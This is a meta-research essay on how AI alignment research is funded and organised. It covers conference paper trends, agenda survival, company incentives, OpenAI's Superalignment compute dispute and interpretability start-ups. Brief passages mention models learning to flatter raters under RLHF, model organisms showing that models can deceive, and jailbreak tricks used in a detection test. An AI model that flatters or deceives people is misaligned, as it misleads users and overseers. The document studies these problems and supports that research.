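Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. The conferences roughly tripled in size over the same period, so safety's share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

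Silva and Oduro report the mix as percentages. Multiplying these by the yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers:

| Group | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking or constraining models | 18% | 60% | 6 | 769 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |
| Everything else, mostly scalable oversight | 9% | 7% | 3 | 88 |

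The second row combines three of the seven groups. Its largest topics are red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, and alignment training, which includes learning from human feedback. It also covers safeguards that block harmful requests, and most safety evaluations.

Agent foundations lost almost all of its share of alignment papers, but its output did not fall. Conferences accepted 37 agent foundations papers over the six years, or about six a year, with no sign of a collapse at any point. To keep its share, the field would have needed about 226 papers in 2025. Interpretability also lost share even though its output grew 22-fold, so a falling share does not by itself show that an agenda is neglected.

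Only about one in 160 safety papers in 2025 was about agent foundations. The field may even have shrunk relative to machine learning as a whole. It had eight papers that year, and would have had about 17 if it had grown as fast as the machine learning conferences. But with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

The 2020 figures are a weak baseline because moving a single paper from one group to another changes that year's shares by three percentage points. The researchers mark any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. A rough 95% range for six papers out of 34 is 8% to 34%. Even the bottom of that range is far above 0.6%, so the share did fall, but by an uncertain amount.

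Part of the rise in research on attacking and constraining models comes from how the papers were sorted. An attack on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability research, while an attack on a language model counts as safety research. A researcher who looked for images that fool a classifier in 2020 and prompts that fool a chatbot in 2025 would enter the safety count only in 2025, despite working on much the same problem. The figures do not show how many of the 769 papers come from researchers who made this kind of switch.

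### What the conferences leave out

The count covers only the main tracks of the ten conferences. It leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, as well as the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many new safety tests are likely to appear. It also misses papers whose connection to safety appears only in the main text, because a model classifies each paper from just its title and abstract.

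Some well-known agendas barely appear in conference proceedings, because much alignment research is published on internet forums or company websites and some of it never goes to a conference. In six years of proceedings, Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, three on model organisms and two on AI control. The *Shallow Review* for 2025 lists 22 pieces of work on control from that year alone.

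This affects theory more than most agendas. The 2025 list has 65 entries under theory and 202 under methods that look inside models, a ratio of about one to three. That year's conferences had one agent foundations paper for every 52 on interpretability. The comparison is loose because the list's theory section is broader than agent foundations and its compilers try to include early-stage work. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that conference proceedings make theoretical work look more marginal than it is. It is harder to tell whether they also exaggerate its decline, because there is no similar list for 2020.

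### A broader definition of safety

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted a similar collection of papers and got very different results. They were studying how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and found that 83% of collaborations were within a single field.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords. Their safety list includes specialised terms such as "corrigibility", but also "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine learning paper. When tested on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also let through 41% of the papers they should have excluded. The researchers therefore had a language model judge from the titles and abstracts whether each of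 the 11,831 papers that passed the keyword filter was about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords. That is not far from the 2,182 safety papers in the other study, but most of the papers are different. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels for 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, the newer study put only 27% in its safety class, 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the labels matched.

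They disagree mainly because Roytburg and Miller use an older and wider definition of safety, which includes any work on making AI systems robust and reliable. A method that helps an image classifier work in bad lighting can count as safety under their definition, while the narrower one counts it as reliability. Other papers use safety terms in a different sense. For example, "conservative" reinforcement learning keeps a system close to the data it has already seen.

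The narrower definition is better suited to questions about alignment, though it also includes a lot of work on people misusing AI. The wider one would probably show slower growth, since researchers were already writing many papers on robustness in 2020. Roytburg and Miller can't determine how the mix of agendas changed, because they don't divide safety into topics and their data lack the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest machine learning conferences.

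### Which agendas survived

The annual *Shallow review*, which began in 2023, is the best record of whether a particular group still has staff, since counts of papers cannot show this. It estimates each agenda's staff and names its funders where possible. The table follows nine agendas through the three lists, hand-picked to include different kinds of funder.

| Agenda | Staff in 2023 | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2025 | Main funders listed |
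|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Developmental interpretability (how structure forms inside a model during training) | 10 | 10 or more | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 2 | 3 | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds, Britain's research agency ARIA |
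| Brain-like AGI safety (how human social instincts work, as a guide for AI) | 1 | 1 | 1–5 | Astera Institute |
| Guaranteed-safe AI (systems that prove their actions meet a safety rule) | about 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 | British government, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Superalignment (OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher) | about 30 | 10–50 | no entry | OpenAI and its investors |
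| Cognitive emulation (AI limited to humanlike reasoning, at the start-up Conjecture) | about 11 | 1–10 | no entry | Plural Platform, Metaplanet and other investors |
| Leap (a start-up selling interpretability tools) | 5 | 1–10 | no entry | Speedinvest, Ride Home, Coefficient Giving, EA Funds |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (a fully mathematical goal for an AI) | about 3 | 1–10 | no entry | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

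Five of the nine still had staff in 2025, and some needed very little money to keep going. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 of $6.4 million for control and $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda. Control began at the nonprofit Redwood Research, but by 2025 the researchers listed under it included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute.

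Several agendas survived under new names, so anyone who searched the later lists for the old names would wrongly conclude that they had ended. Brain-like AGI safety was called "social-instinct AGI" in the first two lists. Guaranteed-safe AI had two entries in 2023, and the compiler wrote that he hoped they would merge. "Prosaic alignment", a term for RLHF and similar methods, became "iterative alignment" in 2024 because the compilers thought an agenda's label should be acceptable to the researchers working on it.

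Superalignment ended as a programme, but work on the problem continued. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the programme a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, worth about $100 million according to the first list. Two years later Arb Research found no named successor at the company. By then Jan Leike, who had helped lead the programme, was working at Anthropic, and an estimated two to 20 people elsewhere were still studying one of its main ideas, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

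Both start-ups in the table had disappeared from the list by 2025, but nine cases are far too few to show that investors are less patient than donors. Leap also had charitable grants, and one of the agendas that depended on a donor disappeared too. Funding doesn't guarantee survival either. A member of one small group, which studied whether an AI's abilities could suddenly outrun its alignment, had received a grant of about $269,000, but by the end of 2023 the project was over and its members had published a post-mortem.

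Some researchers also carry on without funding. In 2024 the three members of Cadenza, a group that looks for signs of dishonesty inside models, were volunteers or funded themselves. The group was still on the list a year later, under an agenda that now had support from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving and the British government. New agendas can also grow quickly. Research on models that misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow task first appeared on the list in 2025, with an estimated 10 to 50 researchers and more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving.

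The compilers admit that the lists are rough. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Their estimate of the staff who work on iterative alignment fell from more than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, although there is no sign that the companies cut these teams in half. A missing entry is also weak evidence that an agenda has ended. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* omitted Steve Byrnes, the researcher behind brain-like AGI safety, while he was still actively working, and the compilers restored his entry after he pointed this out. In 2025 another group complained that Arb Research had listed the group's papers with working links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The list is the best record of which agendas survive, and it depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

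### Money and language models arrived together

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Investment in AI, public attention and the models' abilities all rose in the same period, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects. Silva and Oduro attribute the change in the mix to the models. They point out that red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies put chatbots into use. Before then, there were few chatbots to attack and little reason to build safeguards.

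The growth rates partly support this explanation. Agent foundations, which has little use for language models, grew by about a third in five years. Interpretability grew 22-fold, and the group made up mostly of scalable oversight grew about 29-fold. Both can use language models in experiments. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if a new tool accounted for all of the change.

The roughly 128-fold growth in work on attacking and constraining models is harder to explain this way. Companies that sell chatbots have an obvious interest in such work, which is consistent with a funding explanation. But jailbreak experiments are also cheap, since anyone can run one through a model's public interface. The sorting rules also exaggerate the growth somewhat, and there were so few of these papers in 2020 that three more would have cut the growth rate by a third.

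Silva and Oduro suggest that money could matter because companies' safety frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and those tests influence what can get funded and published. This is plausible, but neither their data nor Roytburg and Miller's record who paid for the papers. The annual lists do name funders, but for the largest agenda they list only "most of the industry". The lists also don't measure results, so we can't tell from them whether the agendas that grew had simply made more progress.

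It is also unclear whether the new papers came mainly from new researchers or established ones. About 16,000 of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers appear only once. Some must be students starting a career in the field. If most are, the growth came largely from recruitment, which leaves room for selection. Others may be established researchers who wrote one paper on a fashionable subject and returned to their usual work, which would be closer to redirection. The collection doesn't show how many authors belong to each group, because it leaves out their work on other subjects.

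## Which alignment research do AI companies pay for?

Conference proceedings seldom show who paid for a paper, but if a company's own staff wrote it, we know the company did. Company publications are therefore a good place to look for the effects of commercial money. From 2022 to mid-2024, the leading developers published mostly on human feedback and interpretability. Commercial interests explain much of this choice of topics, but are a weaker explanation for what the companies did next.

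### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes a paper if one of the companies linked to it on the company's website or employed its first author, and puts each paper in the category that fits it best.

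They also judged how well each kind of research served three company interests. A reputation for safety attracts customers and recruits, and helps a company avoid scandals. Regulation gives companies a reason to develop whatever the law requires or may soon require. The third interest is usefulness, since some safety research also improves the product.

| Research | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
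|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer unlawful answers | Large, since chatbots become much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's computations) | 19 (24%) | Impresses technical recruits more than customers | Helps meet rules on explaining decisions, but may hasten them | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness (coping with unusual inputs) | 10 (13%) | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed in fields such as surgery and driving | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
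| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Good if the model passes | Governments increasingly ask for them | May show how to make models more capable |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | More trust | Little pressure soon | Large |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current AI, including agent foundations) | 2 (3%) | Little public attention | Too speculative to require | Little soon |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | May alarm the public | May invite new rules and lawsuits | Little |
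| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Hard to say who is to blame | Hard to write rules for | Grows as companies deploy more agents |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | Mostly among experts | None known | May allow wider deployment |

The other five papers are about models that seek power and about making models forget dangerous knowledge.

The paper counts roughly match the companies' incentives, but this is weak evidence because Delaney and colleagues both judged the incentives and counted the papers. Honesty research is also an exception. They think it would be extremely valuable to companies, yet they found only three papers on it. Companies may keep such work secret because it improves their products, or the methods may not be ready.

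Interpretability is another awkward case because customers hardly notice it and its economic benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, though 17 appears to be an old total that they did not update when a correction raised it to 19. They suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this work better than general corporate incentives do. If interpretability were an obvious commercial investment, we would expect Anthropic's two competitors to have published similar amounts.

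The count leaves out unpublished research, and the zero for multi-agent safety is misleading. Google DeepMind had already helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI systems cooperate with each other. The search missed this and similar work because, for example, the first author was at another institution or the title lacked the right keywords.

### How a safety method became a product

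Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how commercial value can change the scale of a research agenda. It began as safety research. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They wanted a way to train systems on goals people can recognize but not easily write down.

The method also solved a product problem. A language model without this kind of training predicts what text is likely to come next, so it may respond to a question with more questions. After training on people's preferences, it is much more likely to answer. It is also less likely to insult the user or help with a crime, so the method serves all three of the companies' interests. Delaney and colleagues consider usefulness the largest benefit.

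Customers prefer models trained with RLHF, so even a company with no interest in alignment would pay for the training. This commercial demand makes the method very likely to survive. It also helps to explain why hundreds of people now work on RLHF, though it cannot explain why researchers invented it.

The same demand favours some work on human feedback over the rest. The 31 papers in this category include research on scalable oversight (such as debate between two models), which does not yet improve any product. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick returns. The category's 39% share therefore overstates how much companies support scalable oversight.

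Commercial and safety goals can also conflict within RLHF. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings may learn to flatter them. An alignment researcher would count this as a failure, but a company might not notice the problem at first because its customers are satisfied.

### A forecast put to the test

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that AI companies would have little reason to do much more work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They suggested that these agendas might progress slowly without funding from governments, donors or universities.

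The forecast by Delaney and colleagues was wrong about model organisms, on which companies have since published a great deal. Before the forecast, OpenAI had already announced in 2023 that it would deliberately train misaligned models to test its safety methods, and Anthropic researchers had pioneered the approach. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic might continue this work even against its commercial incentives.

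The forecast for multi-agent safety also looks too pessimistic, since Google DeepMind joined a call for research on the subject in 2026. But that is a smaller commitment than assigning staff, and the company had been interested in the subject all along. Delaney and colleagues had also said the work would become more relevant as companies built more autonomous systems.

Safety by design fits the forecast best. The *Shallow review* for 2025 lists no AI company among the main funders of guaranteed-safe AI, a branch of safety by design. Adopting safety by design would also require the biggest change from a company, which might have to abandon the technology it sells.

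Commercial motives alone don't easily explain why companies pay for research on model organisms. This research produces evidence that a company's own kind of product can deceive people, which could frighten customers and help plaintiffs. Companies may do it anyway because their staff and leaders care about the risk. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale dangers from AI, but Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of topics. They also thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose.

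Alternatively, the incentives may have changed. As models do more work unsupervised, deception becomes a product defect that a company needs to understand. Striking experiments may also help the company recruit researchers. These explanations are plausible, but if any research can count as good for a company's reputation, the commercial explanation fits every outcome and can't predict which research companies will fund.

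The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that commercial value largely determines which research agendas become very large inside companies, while the interests of staff and leaders can sustain smaller ones that earn nothing. Research on model organisms can survive without earning money because many of the experiments are fairly cheap. An agenda that needs a large share of a company's computing power is more vulnerable to commercial pressure.

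### What company researchers neglect

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

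Research on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people use a model. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives the following rates:

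| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Influence on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |

Companies published about twice as often as universities on accuracy, which customers notice quickly, but much less often on medicine and misinformation. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, over alleged harm to teenagers. This comes close to "undone science", because people outside the field had identified a harm that few researchers were studying.

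Commercial incentives are only part of the reason. Universities have no chatbot to protect from lawsuits, but only 6% of their papers covered any of the high-risk subjects, compared with 4% of company papers. Universities may have lacked the data to study them, because companies rarely share their records of how people use their models. A company can therefore influence what outsiders study without funding them, by keeping its data private. Keyword searches miss papers that use other terms, and differences of a few papers could be chance.

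Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Their data cannot separate the two, because both lead researchers to study the model in the laboratory. A company may want to avoid documenting harm to its customers, while a researcher who fears losing control of AI may think that such harm matters less. Model organisms help researchers study catastrophic failures but alarm the public, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. The companies work on them anyway, which suggests that beliefs also have some influence.

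### How company money reaches other researchers

Companies also affect the wider field through the work that other researchers read and build on. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because the study identified funders from the acknowledgements, and some researchers leave funders out.

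Papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations with industry funding, 44 with other funding and 10 with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of papers with other funding, but this comparison is unfair because an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count, while one with other funding needed 893. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, so the threshold is usually higher for larger groups.

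Higher citation counts do not show that the money made the papers influential, because companies also recruit well-known researchers and release widely used software, such as Meta's PyTorch, that other researchers cite. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas interpret this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

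Their evidence that industry-funded research is insular is weaker still. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers two percentage points more than average, but the other groups cited their own papers even more disproportionately. Industry-funded papers also cited work that was about three months newer on average than the work cited by unfunded papers (4.79 years old compared with 5.03).

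These papers cover AI research in general, and their data end before most of the growth in alignment research. The citation gap still matters because, if newcomers choose topics from highly cited papers, company money can spread a research agenda to people the company doesn't fund. Research without industry funding cited mathematics and other theoretical fields more, so this effect might disadvantage theoretical work.

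Computing power gives companies another advantage. In 2012, an image recognition contest unexpectedly showed how well neural networks performed when trained on graphics chips. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, using those outside AI as a comparison. They estimated that large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have without that breakthrough. The top 50 universities published 40 more, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

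They attribute the gap partly to unequal access to computing power. A company can therefore affect which alignment experiments are feasible, as well as which researchers have jobs, inside and outside the company.

### The promise to Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the backing of a rich company and still struggled to get enough computing power. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company argued that RLHF would fail for systems much smarter than people. It put Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike in charge of finding an alternative within four years. Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. This required three kinds of work:

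1. Use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study how models apply what they learn to tasks that people cannot supervise.
2. Automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal computations.
3. Deliberately train misaligned models, and find out whether the safety methods detect the worst of them.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time, so if its capacity grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2% of the total.

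Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20% under any reading of the promise. It got much less computing power through the normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

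Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining roughly 25 people that it was closing the team and moving them to other work. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research division. Such a move could bring safety work closer to the models that customers use, but it also means that nobody has a separate budget to defend.

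OpenAI was launching products while demand was growing rapidly, so the shortage fits Gan's model, in which customers and safety researchers compete for the same chips. Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Internal politics is a strong rival explanation for the team's chip shortage. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win it more chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the dispute. Another said it had existed from the start, which fits competition for chips better, though both explanations could be true.

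OpenAI's leaders also preferred a different kind of research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, emphasized rigorous testing and what could be learned from current models. Kahn interprets this as a move away from theoretical work on future systems. Their emphasis is scientifically reasonable, although it also suits a company with products to release. Neither side said the team's results had been poor.

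Delaney and colleagues note that Leike planned to continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024. They included Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the experiments with weak supervisors, and Steven Bills, who had helped use GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in an older model.

Leike, the team's leader, kept working on the same problem when he changed employer, which we would not expect if the team's researchers had lost confidence in the agenda. One company's withdrawal can therefore end a programme without ending the research, provided another company will pay for it. Both companies depended on the same boom, so a general fall in AI investment could remove that alternative.

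### A change of direction after poor results

At Google DeepMind, an interpretability team changed its priorities for a different reason. The team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks that break down a model's internal activity into simpler parts. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes this activity at one point, the autoencoder approximates it as:

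x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern that the autoencoder learns, each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. In the simplest version, training minimizes:

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term penalizes the use of many patterns at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match a concept people could understand, such as deception. If so, they could read a model's thoughts by checking which patterns were active.

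In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples and computes one weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. They used 4,046 examples for training. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included tricks not found in the training data for getting past a model's safeguards.

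The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single pattern from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 patterns did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose information, because a linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity.

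Smith and colleagues then gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. The method had helped them find misleading patterns in their own data, and they did not abandon it, but they suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They planned to work on other problems, including interpreting model organisms of deception.

Other research supports their decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting poor data. Two of the five researchers also worked on the Google DeepMind tests, so this confirmation is not fully independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), a separate group built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

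Here the disappointing results came before the change in priorities, and there is no sign that Google had cut the team's funding first. We would expect this if the results caused the change. The researchers also described their tests in enough detail for others to challenge them, whereas outsiders know about Superalignment's computing budget mainly through anonymous sources.

Commercial interests could still have influenced which results mattered. The team deliberately chose a task other people cared about, and a cheap detector of harmful requests is useful to a company that runs a chatbot. A researcher who wanted a complete account of how models think might have chosen a different test. But Smith and colleagues had a good scientific reason to choose a practical task. Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so the method is hard to judge without one.

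### Why interpretability attracts so many people

Some alignment researchers suspect that commercial rewards explain why interpretability is so popular. They compare interpretability with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. A rocket that can land at a chosen place on the Moon uses much the same technology as a missile that can hit a chosen city. Scientists could see themselves as explorers while the government paid for military skills. Interpretability researchers may likewise see their work as pure safety research while companies use it to build better models.

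Delaney and colleagues expect that a better understanding of models would make it easier to improve them. The designers of Hyena, an alternative to a central component of language models that needs less computation, used tests from interpretability research to guide their work. Some investors now fund start-ups that hope to sell interpretability tools.

But a possible use does not show why a company pays for the research. One critic of the comparison guesses from personal experience that direct commercial benefits account for less than half of the funding for company teams that work on preventing an AI takeover. The critic especially doubts that companies fund interpretability as a commercial investment. No published accounts support this guess, but it fits the concentration of early papers at Anthropic. Interpretability's share of safety papers at the main conferences also fell after 2020,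 although companies had far more money to spend.

The AI boom could also draw more researchers into interpretability by improving their career prospects, even if nobody expected to profit from their findings. Interpretability researchers learn to run experiments on neural networks, a skill that qualifies them for well-paid engineering jobs. Young researchers may therefore see interpretability as a safer choice than a theoretical agenda, and companies know how to judge applicants with this skill.

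People may also choose interpretability because they already enjoy machine-learning engineering. Following their careers would help to distinguish this from the effect of salaries. If salaries attract them, more people should enter interpretability when engineering pay rises, and many should later move to ordinary engineering jobs. Those who came for the subject should be more likely to stay when those jobs pay better.

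## What happens when alignment research depends on investors?

Some researchers leave the big AI companies to join or start new ones. Tom McGrath led a research team at Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, according to its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. A large company can pay for alignment research with sales of its other products, but a start-up usually depends on venture capital until it has enough customers.

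Investors can redirect a start-up's research after they have put money in, by using their votes or by refusing to invest again unless the founders change direction. They also affect the field earlier, when they select which founders get any money. This selection is much harder to study, because a company that never raised money leaves no papers.

### What a venture investor needs

Venture funds expect many of their companies to fail, so every investment needs some chance of a very large gain. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and wants to triple its money. If six fail and three return only what the fund put in, the tenth has to bring back $270 million, or 27 times the investment. A fund typically has about ten years to repay its own backers. By then it needs to sell its shares, either to a larger company that takes over the start-up or to the public in a stock-market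 listing.

Venture investors want a product that many customers could soon be using, so a research group that earns a modest living from a dozen loyal customers would disappoint them. Interpretability can become a tool for finding and fixing faults in models, while safety evaluations and AI control can become testing and monitoring services. Some work on scalable oversight resembles software that helps people check long technical documents, but agent foundations has no comparable product.

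Four organisations show how this works out in practice.

| Organisation | Known investor money | Valuation | What it offered to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit, which came out of the charity Ought | $9 million in its first round, 2023 | no figure | A research assistant |
| Conjecture | About $10 million by 2023 | no figure | Undecided at first, later controllable AI for businesses |
| Goodfire | About $59 million by the end of 2025, then $150 million in February 2026 | $1.25 billion in 2026 | Tools for understanding and changing models |
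| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion in September 2024, a further round in 2025, and a planned $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026 | $5 billion in 2024, $30 billion in 2025 | Nothing until it has a safe superintelligence |

### How Ought's research became a product

Ought studied whether people and AI models could solve hard problems by breaking the reasoning into steps small enough to check. This is called factored cognition, and it is a form of scalable oversight. If a model's medical advice rests on 50 small judgements, a supervisor who cannot assess the advice as a whole might still be able to assess each judgement. The steps have to be very reliable, though. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 50 will be right only about 60% of the time. Some problems also may not divide into steps.

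Donors paid for this work. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) records $542,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2021. Ought spent donors' money building Elicit, a tool that uses language models to help researchers search and summarise scientific papers. Its commercial plans were vague at first. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA*, Ought's staff said they were trying out donations from users and might launch more commercial products later.

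In 2023 Elicit split from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. According to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*, Ought said that independence would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that the split made financial sense because of the value of the stake Ought kept.

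Elicit kept Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning, and by then had more than 200,000 users a month. Longterm Wiki describes the product as an application of factored cognition, since it divides a literature review into smaller steps that a user can verify. Alignment researchers want to know whether checking each step still works when the model is far more capable than the person checking it and may be trying to deceive them. Scientists who pay for Elicit mainly want accurate summaries, so they have little reason to fund that research.

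Elicit existed before investors arrived, so they did not push Ought into making a product. But their money gave the part of Ought's work that had users a way to grow, while the more abstract experiments had no such funding, so investment still affected which parts of Ought's work survived.

### Why Conjecture kept changing its agenda

Conjecture's founders came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built some of the largest open-source language models of its time. Conjecture (2022) announced three research directions: new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability methods that would work on very large models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. It also planned to host independent researchers and help them develop new agendas. Its investors included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency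 exchange FTX collapsed that November.

Conjecture started with no particular product in mind. In replies to questions under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, its founders said that they held a supermajority of the votes and the only board seat, and that they had told investors they never intended to give up control. Conjecture is therefore a useful test of whether having investors changes research even when they cannot outvote the researchers.

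Conjecture's alignment research changed a great deal within a year. *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team had studied why a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The team proposed studying polytopes instead of neurons. Polytopes are regions of possible inputs within which a network behaves like one simple linear formula. Meanings were less mixed in polytopes than in neurons, but the team could not say what anyone should do differently as a result. An essay describing language models as simulators of many characters was popular, but experienced researchers did not find it helpful. Conjecture's incubator, Refine, failed to produce radically new research agendas, and the company decided not to run it again soon.

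Conjecture still believed that the field needed a wide range of approaches, but said it had too little money to pursue them all and would concentrate on one unifying agenda. So it narrowed its research because it lacked money, though it chose much of what to drop because the results had been disappointing.

In the retrospective, Conjecture also admits unusually directly that seeking money affected its research, but it was seeking that money from donors rather than investors. It spent several months making its work easier for the established funders of alignment research to follow, which slowed it down. It regretted this and thought it should have built products and approached venture investors sooner.

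In February 2023, Conjecture made cognitive emulation its main agenda. In the announcement, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Conjecture described its goal as building AI systems with predictable limits, a simpler step than building a fully aligned general AI. In *Our Story*, Conjecture later presented the same approach to businesses that want models to behave predictably.

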